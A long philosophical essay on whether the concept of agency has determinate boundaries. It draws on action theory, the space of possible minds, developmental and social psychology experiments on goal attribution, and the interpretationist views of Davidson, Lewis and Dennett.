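# Does the concept of agency have determinate boundaries across possible minds?

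## What does it mean to ask where agency ends?

An agent is something that acts. A woman who walks downstairs to fetch a book is acting, but if she trips on the last step, the fall is something that happens to her. Agency is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity, and philosophers have taken most of their examples from adult humans. But people also call animals, companies and some machines agents, and they disagree about how widely the word should apply. They disagree about particular cases, and also about whether there is any fact, across everything that could exist, as to which things are agents.

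The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* observes that, in a broad sense, agency is virtually everywhere, because whenever two things interact causally, each acts on the other. Acid acts on zinc, for example, and the moon acts on the tides. The philosophical dispute concerns a narrower sense, in which the woman is an agent and the acid is not.

### The standard account of action

Elizabeth Anscombe, in 1957, and Donald Davidson, in 1963, gave the narrower use its most influential analysis. They explained action in general in terms of intentional action. Suppose you come home, turn on the light, and unknowingly alert a burglar. Alerting him is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". If you had stumbled against the switch in the dark, the event would not have been intentional under any description, so on this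 view it would not have been your action.

They also connected acting intentionally with acting for a reason. A reason in their sense has two parts, a goal and the agent's view of how to reach it. For example, you want to see the hallway, and you think the switch will light it. Later writers have weakened the connection, mostly by treating intentions as separate states rather than as pairs of desires and beliefs, but most still accept that acting intentionally and acting for a reason are closely related.

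Davidson's work also provided the basis for the causal theory that is now standard. It holds that you act intentionally when mental states that make sense of your movement also cause it in the right way. Davidson's example of a climber shows why "in the right way" is needed. The climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and forms the intention to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands go slack. The right mental state has caused the right movement, but the climber has not acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks such "deviant causal chains" as the most serious and persistent problem for the theory. A minority of philosophers avoid the problem by dropping the causal claim. They hold that a reason explains an action by revealing its goal and need not be one of its causes.

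Harry Frankfurt raised a related objection in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, he argued that the standard theory fails to account for the agent's guidance of an action while it is under way. This guidance is plausibly what the climber lacks, and much simpler creatures seem to have it.

### How much does agency require?

The main division in the subject is between demanding and undemanding notions of agency. On a demanding notion, an agent acts for reasons that it can assess. It can treat a goal and a belief as premises, see what follows from them, and reconsider them. Davidson accepted that only human beings qualify, because he thought that nothing without a language could have the relevant attitudes. On an undemanding notion, an agent needs only goal-directed control, which means steering towards some state of affairs and correcting for whatever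 pushes it off course. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues argued that even bacteria are minimal agents, though their account requires rather more than goal-directed control.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the standard theory might describe only one central kind of agency, the intentional kind, and leave room for more basic kinds. The bacterium would then not be a counterexample to the theory. Frankfurt drew a similar distinction among more sophisticated agents in 1971, when he argued that the capacity to reflect on one's own motives separates persons from other agents, which implies that some agents are not persons. But anyone who distinguishes two kinds of agency still has to explain what makes both of them agency.

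Six cases help to keep the rival notions honest.

- A person going about her day. Every account must get this one right.
- A spider crossing the floor. Frankfurt contrasted a spider that moves its own legs with one whose legs a boy moves by strings. Most people feel that only the unstrung spider is doing something, though few would credit it with reasons it can assess.
- A thermostat. It holds a room near a set temperature by switching the heating on and off, so it too corrects for disturbances. A defender of the undemanding notion must either admit it or say what the spider has that it lacks.
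- A firm. It signs contracts, borrows money and changes its plans. Philosophers dispute whether its agency is anything over and above that of its members, and whether it makes sense to credit a group with beliefs and desires at all.
- A language model, which is a program trained on large quantities of text to produce more text. Ask it for its reasons and it will supply some, which no spider can do. Yet it has no metabolism to maintain, and Barandiaran and colleagues require one, so their account excludes it while including bacteria. There is also a question about what the candidate is. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a view on which the underlying model has agency and playacts the human-like assistant that users meet.
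- A being whose behaviour no human could read. Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* has a sentient ocean that throws up enormous structures which its human observers never manage to understand. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), imagines an entity whose behaviour seems as complex as that of a whole human society and remains completely inscrutable. He was asking about consciousness, but the case serves equally well for agency.

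### Extension and the space of possible minds

The first five cases exist. The sixth may never have existed and may never exist, so it needs some defence as evidence about anything.

The defence depends on how broadly we define the extension of a concept. Philosophers usually use "extension" for the actual things a concept applies to, and treat merely possible cases as a matter of its "intension". The question of where agency ends concerns extension in a wider sense, which includes everything, actual or possible, that the concept correctly applies to. An example from W. V. Quine shows the difference. The phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply, near enough, to the same actual animals, so they have the same extension in the usual sense. They have different extensions in the wider sense, because there could be an animal with a heart and some other way of cleaning its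 blood. Two accounts of agency might likewise agree about every agent that has ever lived but disagree about a possible one. If we checked them only against actual cases, we would never find out that they differed, or which was right.

Possible minds are all the minds that could exist, whether or not they ever do. Discussion of them in its current form goes back to the philosopher Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, credits Sloman with the phrase and includes in the space the biological minds on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but never did, and every artificial intelligence that someone might build.

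Sloman's paper mainly proposed a method for studying minds. According to the summary in *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), Sloman took "behaving systems" as his field and wanted both to describe what different minds can do and to explain those abilities by the systems' designs. He denied that there is a simple division between things with minds and things without. He also rejected the idea of a continuum of minds, because the space has many discontinuities. Sloman later made the same point about designs and the niches they suit. He argued that evaluating a design seldom gives a yes or a no, and more often gives a list of trade-offs, but that some differences between designs are still abrupt. He would therefore advise someone looking for a single boundary of mind to study the many smaller boundaries instead.

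Yampolskiy's own, more mathematical approach treats minds as programs that exhibit intelligence when a suitable system runs them. He argues that there are infinitely many. Given a mind whose favourite number is *N*, one can copy it and change the number to *N* + 1. If a single difference in knowledge makes a different mind, the copy is a new mind, and one can repeat this without end. This infinity is countable because one can write every program as a string of binary digits, and so as a whole number.

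This infinity consists of minds that don't differ in any interesting way, and it depends on a generous view of what "could exist" means. Yampolskiy notes that if every mind needs a physical embodiment, the limits of physics may set a maximum size. His definition also includes only minds that can actively interact with their environment. That requires something close to agency, so nobody could find the edge of agency by searching within his space of minds. The search needs a space that also contains non-agents. Sloman's behaving systems are a better choice because they include things like thermostats, whether or not a thermostat is an agent.

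### Four ways to lack a determinate boundary

A concept has a determinate boundary if, for every possible case, there is a fact about whether the concept applies, even if no one can discover it. Yampolskiy points out that Rice's theorem is an obstacle to a general test for minds, because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of its input-output behaviour. Even if no algorithm can sort every program correctly, each program might still definitely be a mind or definitely not be one.

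Real failures of determinacy come in at least four forms, and they call for different responses.

Vagueness is the most familiar way for a concept to lack determinate boundaries. A newborn's arms jerk by reflex, and a two-year-old reaches for a cup because she wants it. She began to act somewhere in between, but it seems absurd to name the day, and in the middle months there may be no fact about whether a particular swipe at a toy was an action. Some philosophers, most prominently Timothy Williamson, hold that a sharp line exists even here but that we cannot know where it is. On that view, vagueness is a form of ignorance rather than indeterminacy. Even if they are wrong, vagueness is a limited problem, since borderline cases are compatible with any number of clear ones on either side.

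An ambiguous word covers several concepts, each of which may have sharp boundaries. Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* gives the example of a sleepwalker who gets dressed and opens a door. The sleepwalker must have seen the clothes and the handle, and whoever sees things must be conscious. But the sleepwalker is also asleep, and whoever is asleep is unconscious. Sloman concludes that "conscious" stands for a family of different notions, with no single thing behind it to be explained. "Agent" may be ambiguous in the same way. If the demanding and undemanding notions are two separate concepts, then the spider falls under one and outside the other, and arguing about whether it is *really* an agent is like arguing about whether a bank is really beside a river. Using a different word for each concept would help resolve the argument, whereas more evidence about spiders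 would not.

A question is relative when it has no answer until some parameter is set. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, so whether she is moving depends on the frame of reference. Whether a thermostat is an agent may similarly depend on where we draw the system's boundary. The small box on the wall is a switch that opens and closes with the temperature, while the box, boiler and room together form a system that keeps its own temperature steady as the weather changes. Someone who thinks agency depends on such choices need not think it is vague, because the answer may be exact once the choice is made. But there may be nothing in the world that favours one choice over another.

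Open-endedness is the strangest of the four, because it can arise even when every individual case is clear. The standard illustration comes from set theory. Given any collection of sets, *C*, let *R* be the set of all members of *C* that are not members of themselves. If *R* were in *C*, it would be a member of itself exactly when it was not, which is a contradiction, so *R* lies outside *C*. Any collection of sets can therefore be used to specify a set it leaves out, and on one reading of this result, no statement covers all sets. Being infinite is not enough to make a collection open-ended. Yampolskiy's series of minds with their favourite numbers is infinite, but a single rule generates the whole series and a single sentence describes it. Agency would be open-ended only if any definite stock of possible agents could be used to specify an agent outside it.

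### Two answers

People often explain a thing's behaviour by crediting it with goals, beliefs and understanding. This report calls that habit the attribution practice. One answer to the question of where agency ends is that to be an agent is simply to be something that this practice, properly carried out, would count as one. A sailor who curses the spiteful sea does not make it an agent, because he is not carrying out the practice properly. The best-known position of this type is interpretationism, the view that having beliefs and desires consists in being correctly interpretable as having them. The other answer is that people discover some agents through the practice, but what makes something an agent is a feature of the thing itself, which it could have even if no human would ever detect it.

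The two answers disagree about whether agency is more like being fashionable or being gold. A hat is fashionable because of how people regard it, so no hat is fashionable if everyone everywhere would fail to recognise it as fashionable. Whether a lump of metal is gold doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and there was gold before there were people.

They can agree about the person and, with some effort, about the spider, but they disagree most clearly about the being nobody could interpret. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan considers the parallel question about consciousness. He argues that if an entity's behaviour stayed unintelligible after the best efforts of the best scientists, the language of consciousness would not apply to it, and there would be no hidden fact about its experience. He regards the opposite thought, that it might have an inner life forever closed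 to us, as a relapse into dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are separate. It is a separate question whether his reasoning carries over to agency. Consciousness seems private and action does not, and that difference could be used to argue either way.

Neither answer by itself settles whether the boundary is determinate. If the way people use "agent" fixes its extension, the boundary is as firm as that use, and people are unsure whether thermostats and firms count. If the extension goes beyond that use, it may have an exact edge, as the extension of "gold" does, since an atom is gold exactly when it has 79 protons. But it may equally be like the extension of "mountain", since mountains existed before anyone pointed at them, yet no exact point separates a mountain from the valley.

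## How do people decide that something has goals?

Anyone who thinks that our attributions determine which things are agents needs to know how people attribute goals. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1940s. Some of their best evidence comes from showing people things that are clearly not alive and recording how they interpret what they see.

### Triangles that fight

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film about two and a half minutes long. The film shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard cutouts slightly between exposures.

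They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened in the film. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the movements as the actions of living beings. Most saw people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story.

A second group of 36 were told to treat the movements as the actions of persons, and then answered questions. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. Thirty-three said the disc went into the "house" because it was afraid or wanted shelter. Half said the triangles were two men fighting over a woman.

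The second group's answers probably overstate how far people agree. One of the questions, "Why did the two triangles fight?", assumed that they fought. Heider had also put a story into the film. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, he wrote in his 1983 autobiography that he had thought of the small triangle and the disc as lovers or friends, and of the large triangle as a bully. So the viewers largely recovered that story. The first group watched the same film, but at least nobody had told them to look for persons.

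A third group, of 44 women, watched the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied far more, and they had very different ideas about what the agents wanted. One viewer saw a prisoner escaping his executioner, another saw parents quarrelling over a child, and a third saw Man struggling with Woman, Evil and Fate.

Heider and Simmel also tried to work out what in the film produced these impressions. Whenever a figure and the door moved together, viewers saw the figure pushing or pulling the door, never the door pushing the figure. Their shared movement alone can't explain this, because the two were in contact and moved at the same time. Heider and Simmel attributed it to the rest of the film, where the figures moved by themselves and the door never did. They thought that if the door had moved around by itself and the triangle had not, viewers would have seen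 the door push the triangle.

### What infants expect

Adults might have learned to find characters in moving shapes from the many stories and cartoons they have seen, but infants have seen far fewer. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested one-year-olds with an animation in which a small circle repeatedly reached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them.

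Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters took the rectangle away. The small circle now either made its usual jump, over nothing, or went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. Researchers usually take longer looking as a sign that an infant did not expect what it saw. On that reading, the infants expected the circle to take the shortest path to its goal.

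Other infants had first watched a version in which the rectangle stood behind the small circle, out of its way, but the circle still jumped. These infants then looked about equally at the jump and the straight path. In both versions the circle set off by itself and changed direction, so those features can't explain the difference. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports that nine-month-olds show the same pattern.

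Not everyone accepts the method. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, note that some researchers think infants' looking reflects what infants prefer to look at rather than what they expect. The comparison group addresses the simplest version of this objection, because if infants just liked watching jumps, that group should have looked longer at the jump too.

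It is less clear what the infants attribute. The 1995 paper credited them with the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Csibra and Gergely, who co-wrote that paper, later argued for something weaker. On Csibra's account, an infant only has to relate the action to a goal and to any obstacles. It need not suppose that the circle believes or wants anything, because doing so would lead to exactly the same predictions in these experiments. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) illustrates the difference with the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" names a goal, while "It wanted to be on the other side" names a state of the chicken's mind.

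If they are right, children first have something like the undemanding notion of agency and then build the demanding one from it. That might help explain why adults use a single word for both.

Even the simpler way of thinking lets infants infer things they have not seen. In another experiment that Csibra describes, a screen hid the area beneath the jumping ball. When the screen went away, one-year-olds looked longer if there was nothing behind it than if there was an obstacle. They had apparently inferred from the jump that there was an obstacle.

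### How the cues go wrong

Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, distinguish three types of cue that might prompt people to attribute goals: human features such as hands and faces, self-propelled movement, and behaviour that suits the circumstances. The last type includes taking an efficient path to an end and making a detour around an obstacle.

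All of these cues can mislead. To call an attribution a mistake, we need some standard besides the attribution itself, and philosophers disagree about which standard is right. But nearly everyone agrees on many cases.

Apparent self-propulsion is neither necessary nor sufficient for having goals. Popcorn leaps about in a pan without anything visibly pushing it, but it has no goals. A crocodile lying motionless under the water is hunting, and a balloonist who rises and sinks to catch the winds she wants is going somewhere on purpose, although the wind does all the pushing.

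Csibra reports that one-year-olds attribute goals more readily to shapes that seem to move by themselves than to shapes that something else has launched. But self-propulsion may not be necessary. Biro and colleagues showed 42 one-year-olds a circle that was knocked into motion by another circle and then flew over an obstacle. The obstacle's height varied from trial to trial, and the circle always just cleared the top. After the obstacle was removed, the infants looked longer at the old arc than at a straight path. The effect was only just statistically significant, but if it is real, infants will attribute a goal even to an object that something else set in motion, provided that its path fits the obstacle.

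Efficiency misleads in a different way. A dropped stone takes the shortest route to the ground, but we don't conclude that it wants to be there. A child who hops along an empty pavement looks like the circle that jumped over nothing, so an observer who applied the infants' test would find no goal, even though hopping is her goal. A man who takes the long way home because he wrongly thinks the bridge is closed will also seem aimless to anyone who doesn't know what he thinks. Nobody can judge whether a path is efficient without first guessing where it leads and what is in the way, and if the guess is wrong, a sensible agent can seem to have no goal.

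Going round obstacles is an unreliable sign of a goal too. A stream goes round a rock without having a goal, and a burglar who has one may go home when he finds the window locked. Biro and colleagues also describe an experiment in which six-and-a-half-month-olds attributed a goal to a person and to a humanoid robot, but not to a box that moved by itself. Csibra then had the box go round an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and six-month-olds did attribute a goal to it. Whether infants attributed a goal to the box seems to have depended on how much they had seen its behaviour vary.

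Human features can be an equally unreliable sign of goals. In an experiment by Amanda Woodward, which Biro and colleagues recount, six- and nine-month-olds watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys. When the toys changed places, the infants seemed to expect the hand to follow the toy, but they showed no such expectation about a rod or a mechanical claw. Someone was presumably operating the claw, so its movement had a goal that the infants missed.

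Sometimes the cues conflict. Biro and colleagues discuss an animation in which one disc veers unpredictably while another follows it at a steady speed. If we go by self-propulsion, the disc in front looks alive, but the one behind could be a heat-seeking device. The one behind looks alive if we go by adjustment to circumstances, because it keeps correcting its course to catch the other. Adults readily call both discs animate, but no simple rule for combining the cues gives that answer.

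### Ranking minds

Other psychologists have asked people directly about familiar beings. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) ran an online survey about thirteen characters, including a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a baby, several adults, God, and Kismet, a robot designed for social interaction. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on a single question, such as which of the two is more capable of feeling pain. Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, covering eighteen mental capacities and six personal judgments.

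They then used factor analysis, a method for identifying a few dimensions that underlie many related ratings, and found two. The first, which they called Experience, included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. The second, Agency, included self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for another 8 per cent. Respondents rated God high in Agency and low in Experience. Their views on how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated mainly with its Agency, and their views on how painful it would be to harm the character correlated mainly with its Experience.

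"Agency" here is closer to the demanding notion than to the undemanding one, since it includes telling right from wrong. It also leaves out much that philosophers would include. On the standard account of action, an agent acts from a desire and a belief, but Gray and colleagues found that desire went mostly with Experience. They also combined "making plans" and "working toward" a goal in a single question, though a spider might work toward a goal without making plans.

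Any survey of this design also provides limited evidence about boundaries. Respondents said which of two characters had *more* of a capacity, so their answers rank the characters but don't show which ones respondents think have the capacity, just as ranking people by height doesn't show which of them are tall.

Respondents' backgrounds may have made some difference. More religious respondents saw less Agency in the chimpanzee, the dog, the girl and the woman, and more in God. But Gray and colleagues ran 234 comparisons of this kind and found 23 significant differences. Chance alone would produce about twelve at the usual five per cent threshold, so any single difference is weak evidence.

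Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, made the more basic objection that this method shows how people sort beings, and that many researchers had wrongly taken it to show how people sort mental capacities. To study how people sort capacities, they first asked 405 American adults to each judge either a beetle or a robot on forty of them. They chose these two because they expected people to disagree about them, which would show which capacities people tend to grant or refuse together. A repeat of the study had 406 participants. Another 200 people judged the beetle and the robot side by side, and a final 431 each judged one of 21 things, ranging from an adult human to a stapler.

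All four studies produced three groups of capacities, which Weisman and colleagues called body, heart and mind. Working toward a goal and making choices fell under mind, alongside seeing and remembering. Having desires fell under body and holding beliefs under heart, although Weisman and colleagues suspect that people took "beliefs" to mean moral or personal convictions. The capacity to have intentions was spread across all three groups.

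They also repeated the original survey with its original method and again found Experience and Agency. The two results don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. A later survey of about 700 adults and 700 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu found that people in all five countries separated cognitive abilities from bodily sensations, but differed over where social and emotional abilities belong.

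The surveys probably don't show that "agent" is ambiguous, even though they place desires, goals and intentions in different groups. Factor analysis groups capacities by whether people's ratings of them rise and fall together. Two quite different capacities could be grouped together because people attribute them to the same things, as they would hearts and kidneys. Capacities could also fall into separate groups even if agency requires both.

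### Attributing goals correctly

Studies like these can show which things people treat as agents and how closely they agree, but even unanimous agreement would not show that those things are agents. Nearly everyone in Heider and Simmel's first group described the figures as living beings, though presumably none of them would have maintained afterwards that the cardboard had intentions. Heider and Simmel compared their work to research on how people see colour and movement, and said they wanted to know what the responses depended on, not whether they were correct.

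Someone who thinks agency is a feature of the thing itself will treat the cues as evidence of agency. In the same way, people use yellowness to find gold, but overrule it when they have a better test.

The evidence is more useful to an interpretationist, whose theory of agency needs an account of what *correct* interpretation involves. The experiments show some of what this involves. People attribute a goal, use it to predict what will happen next, and can withdraw it if the prediction fails. This already gives the interpretationist a reason to exclude the triangle. If you put your hand in front of the screen, the triangle will not go round it. The film runs exactly as before, and the story about a bully pursuing the disc no longer predicts anything.

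Disagreement between observers is also evidence, but philosophers can interpret it differently. Suppose careful observers who knew everything about a real creature's behaviour still disagreed about what it wanted, as the women who saw the film backwards did. An interpretationist could conclude that there was no fact about which goal the creature had. An opponent could reply that it had one definite goal and that some of the observers were wrong about it. Counting the observers on each side would not settle the dispute, because both philosophers could accept the count.

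## Is being an agent the same as being interpretable as one?

According to interpretationism, to have beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpreted as having them. If interpretationism and the standard account of action are both right, a thing is an agent exactly when a correct interpretation of it includes reasons for what it does.

Nearly everything then depends on what makes an interpretation correct. The philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett gave the best-known answers. They agree about ordinary people but disagree about stranger cases.

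### Starting from nothing

In 1973, Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has no dictionary or bilingual friend. She has to work out what he means and thinks from his behaviour and circumstances alone. Davidson called this radical interpretation.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson*, Davidson had already argued that a theory of truth adapted from the logician Alfred Tarski's work could explain how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. Radical interpretation was his account of how anyone could construct such a theory for a living speaker.

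An interpreter who knows neither what a speaker believes nor what his words mean faces a circular problem, because what he says depends on both. She could guess the meaning of "Es regnet" if she knew that he believed it was raining, but to tell from his words that he believed this, she would need to know what they meant.

Davidson's interpreter starts from assent, since she can often tell that a speaker takes a sentence to be true before she knows what it means. For example, he nods at "Es regnet" in the rain and shakes his head at it in the sun. She records many such reactions, along with the circumstances of each.

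She then applies what Davidson called the principle of charity, assuming that the speaker is mostly right about his surroundings and that his beliefs mostly fit together. This gives her a rough idea of what he believes, which she can use to work out what his words mean. If he is usually right about the weather and assents to "Es regnet" when it rains, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

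Her guesses also have to fit together, because each word must make the same contribution in every sentence where it occurs, such as "Es regnet nicht". Once she has a system that works, she can use it to find the speaker's mistakes. If he assents to "Es regnet" when a garden sprinkler is wetting the window, she should conclude that he mistook the sprinkler for rain, because otherwise she would have to give "regnet" a strange meaning that fits nothing else he says.

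Davidson thought that interpretation required charity because an interpreter could identify a false belief only against a background of true ones. If someone seemed wrong about everything, she would have no grounds for thinking that his beliefs were about rain or anything else.

Desire adds another unknown. A woman reaches for the left-hand glass of two. Perhaps she wants water and thinks that glass holds water, or perhaps she wants gin and thinks it holds gin. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey found a way to separate belief from desire by looking at choices between gambles. Suppose the woman prefers pears to plums. Offer her a pear if a coin lands heads and a plum if it lands tails, or the same bet with the fruits swapped. Let *p* be her degree of belief in heads, and *u* the strength of her desire for each fruit. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, then

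*p* · *u*(pear) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(plum) = *p* · *u*(plum) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(pear),

which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*u*(pear) − *u*(plum)) = 0. She does prefer pears, so *p* must be ½. Her choices have revealed a belief without anyone first knowing how much she likes either fruit. The bet can then serve as a ruler for her desires, since anything she values exactly as much as the bet lies halfway between the pear and the plum.

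Ramsey's method is poorly suited to radical interpretation because someone has to explain the bets to the speaker in words he understands. In later papers Davidson therefore started from which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true, since identifying this preference does not require a shared language. Using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, he argued that a rich enough pattern of these preferences would show how strongly the speaker believes each sentence and how much he wants it to be true. The interpreter could then work out what the sentences mean by seeing how the speaker's surroundings change his beliefs. She assigns and tests beliefs, desires and meanings together.

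The mathematics only works if the preferences are coherent. Someone who prefers pears to plums, plums to figs and figs to pears has no consistent strengths of desire to measure. An interpreter can find lapses like this, but in a creature with no coherence at all she would find no beliefs or desires to assign. This is one reason Davidson took rationality to be part of having attitudes, not just a common feature of the creatures that have them.

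### Solving for Karl

Lewis's version, published in reply to Davidson in 1974, gives the interpreter much more information. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Lewis's statement of the problem, which is to start from the physical facts about Karl, the person being interpreted, and "solve for the rest". What remains to be solved for is what Karl believes, desires and means.

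As Chalmers points out, Davidson restricted his interpreter to behaviour, while Lewis let his interpreter use every physical fact about Karl, including facts about his brain. Lewis knew that nobody had this much information about a real person. He used the interpreter to dramatise his actual question, which was how the physical facts determine the mental ones.

Lewis also understood charity differently. His interpreter credits Karl with the beliefs and desires that someone with Karl's history ought to have, even if they differ from her own. She would expect a medieval farmer to believe that the sun went round the earth, because that belief, though wrong, was a sensible response to what he had seen and heard.

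### Three ways to predict a chess player

To take Dennett's intentional stance towards a thing, you work out what a rational agent in its position ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasts this with the design stance, in which you predict that a thing will work as designed, and with the physical stance, in which you apply the laws of physics.

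Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares all three using the Game of Life, John Conway's simulated world of square cells. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. The entire physics of this world consists of three rules: if exactly three neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next tick; if exactly two are on, it stays as it is; otherwise, it will be off.

Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A "glider" of five cells moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" destroys gliders that run into it. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer from such parts. William Poundstone, whose book on the game Dennett uses, estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen about three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

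Dennett imagines a giant configuration like this running a chess program that plays against itself. Say black has left its queen where a white rook can safely take it, and you want to know what the cells will do next.

From the physical stance, you count the neighbours of a few trillion cells at each of a few hundred thousand ticks. This method is always right, but it is too slow for you to finish. From the design stance, you ignore the cells and follow the program's instructions as the computer carries them out. This is much quicker, but you will go wrong if a stray glider drifts in and breaks something. From the intentional stance, you look at the chess position and predict that white will take the queen. This takes a moment and fails only if the machine breaks or the program plays badly.

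The intentional stance also lets us see a similarity that the other calculations leave out. An ordinary laptop running the same program has different parts and obeys different physical laws, but it will take the queen too. Someone who only calculated what cells and circuits did would have two long, unrelated predictions and wouldn't know that the two machines had anything in common.

### Are the patterns really there?

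Dennett uses a mathematical account of patterns to answer the natural suspicion that all this reflects our convenience rather than facts about the machine. He prints a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars takes far fewer, even if some dots are wrong and have to be listed. Picking out one dot among 900 takes at most ten bits, so a picture with nine wrong dots needs about ninety bits on top of the rule. This advantage shrinks as the errors multiply, and it disappears when the dots are completely random.

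Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with that description. Creatures with different senses might see patterns that were there all along but that humans miss. On his view, beliefs and desires are real because they let us describe people far more briefly. You can predict that someone will duck when you throw a brick at him, but nobody could do that by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles.

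This lets Dennett answer the charge that the intentional stance is no better than astrology. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but he remarks that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

Compression also explains why a dropped stone is not an agent. "It wants to reach the ground" predicts nothing that "it falls" does not. An intentional description of a thermostat provides hardly more compression, since "it wants the room at twenty degrees" is about as long as "it turns the heating on below twenty degrees". The compression is greater for a spider, and far greater for a person. But it comes in degrees, and Dennett doesn't say how much is enough. If agency depends on how much an intentional description compresses, it probably has a vague boundary.

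Dennett thinks there is something self-contradictory about an indiscernible pattern, because a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition. But this definition doesn't settle who has to be able to recognise the pattern, which is a problem for every kind of interpretationism.

### Is anything left over?

Suppose the intentional stance has worked on some system for years, including in situations nobody had planned for. The system finds new ways to pursue its goals when the old ones fail, and it changes course when it gets new information. A sceptic grants all this but asks whether the system *really* wants anything. The interpretationist replies by asking what is missing. It can't be anything people ordinarily check before crediting each other with desires, because the system passes every such check. If it is something nobody has ever checked for, it is hard to see why the word "want"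 should require it.

Jerry Fodor thought that a belief has to be a structure in the head, something like a sentence in an inner language, and that interpretation works because it picks up, through some noise, the orderly process inside. Dennett replies that behaviour can be orderly without an inner copy of that order, just as a bird's wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. He also shows that two opposite processes can produce nearly the same picture of black bars. One prints sharp bars and adds noise, and the other starts with blurry clusters of dots and repeatedly sharpens them.

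That reply shows that other explanations are possible, but Fodor's could still be true. If researchers did find sentences in the head, an interpretationist could accept them as the way human brains produce the pattern. She would only deny that every possible agent must have them.

People often act on desires they are not aware of at the time, so it would take a further argument to show that a thing must be conscious to be an agent, rather than merely interpretable as one.

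A better objection comes from Davidson's climber, who was holding his companion on a rope when his hands went slack from nerves. The interpretation "he let go in order to drop him" fits his movements, but he did not let go on purpose. An interpretationist can answer that it fits only what happened. If the rope had caught on his belt, a man trying to drop his companion would have pulled it free, but the climber would not have. A correct interpretation therefore has to cover what the agent would have done as well as what he did.

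The argument that nothing is left over shows at most that whatever is reliably interpretable is an agent. It does not show that every agent is interpretable, which must also be true for agency and interpretability to coincide. A completely paralysed woman may have beliefs and plans that no behaviour reveals. Lewis can deal with her more easily than Davidson can, since his interpreter may examine her brain. Davidson would presumably have to appeal to what she would do if she could move. Neither answer helps with an agent whose behaviour and inner workings would both baffle any interpreter, and interpretationists have to say that no such agent is possible.

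### Two interpretations of Ella

W. V. Quine argued that two translators could produce different manuals for the same language, each fitting everything the speakers say and do, with no fact to decide between them. Davidson extended this to attitudes but didn't find it alarming. He compared it to measuring temperature, where 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit don't conflict because they describe the same temperature on different scales.

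Dennett thinks the conflict can be more serious. He imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who have each worked out what a woman called Ella believes and wants. They agree in outline, but each has simplified her behaviour in his own way and treats what doesn't fit as noise, so their predictions sometimes differ, even about whether she will kill herself. If she does, as Brown predicted, Jones counts it as one of his misses. Over the years, each is right about equally often, and neither can find a way to improve. Dennett concludes that there could be two equally real patterns in Ella's behaviour, and no further fact about which one contains her real beliefs.

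Lewis was more hopeful. He held that finding two perfect but substantially different solutions for Karl would only show that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints on a solution. He admitted that this was a statement of faith, but Dennett has not refuted it. Dennett describes how a tie could arise between Brown and Jones, but both ignore so much detail that a tie would be no surprise. An interpreter with all of Lewis's physical facts might break it.

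Even if Dennett is right, there may still be a fact about whether Ella is an agent. Brown and Jones disagree about what she wants, but both explain what she does by her reasons. If, on every equally good interpretation, a thing acts for reasons, an interpretationist can say that it is definitely an agent, even if some of its reasons are indeterminate.

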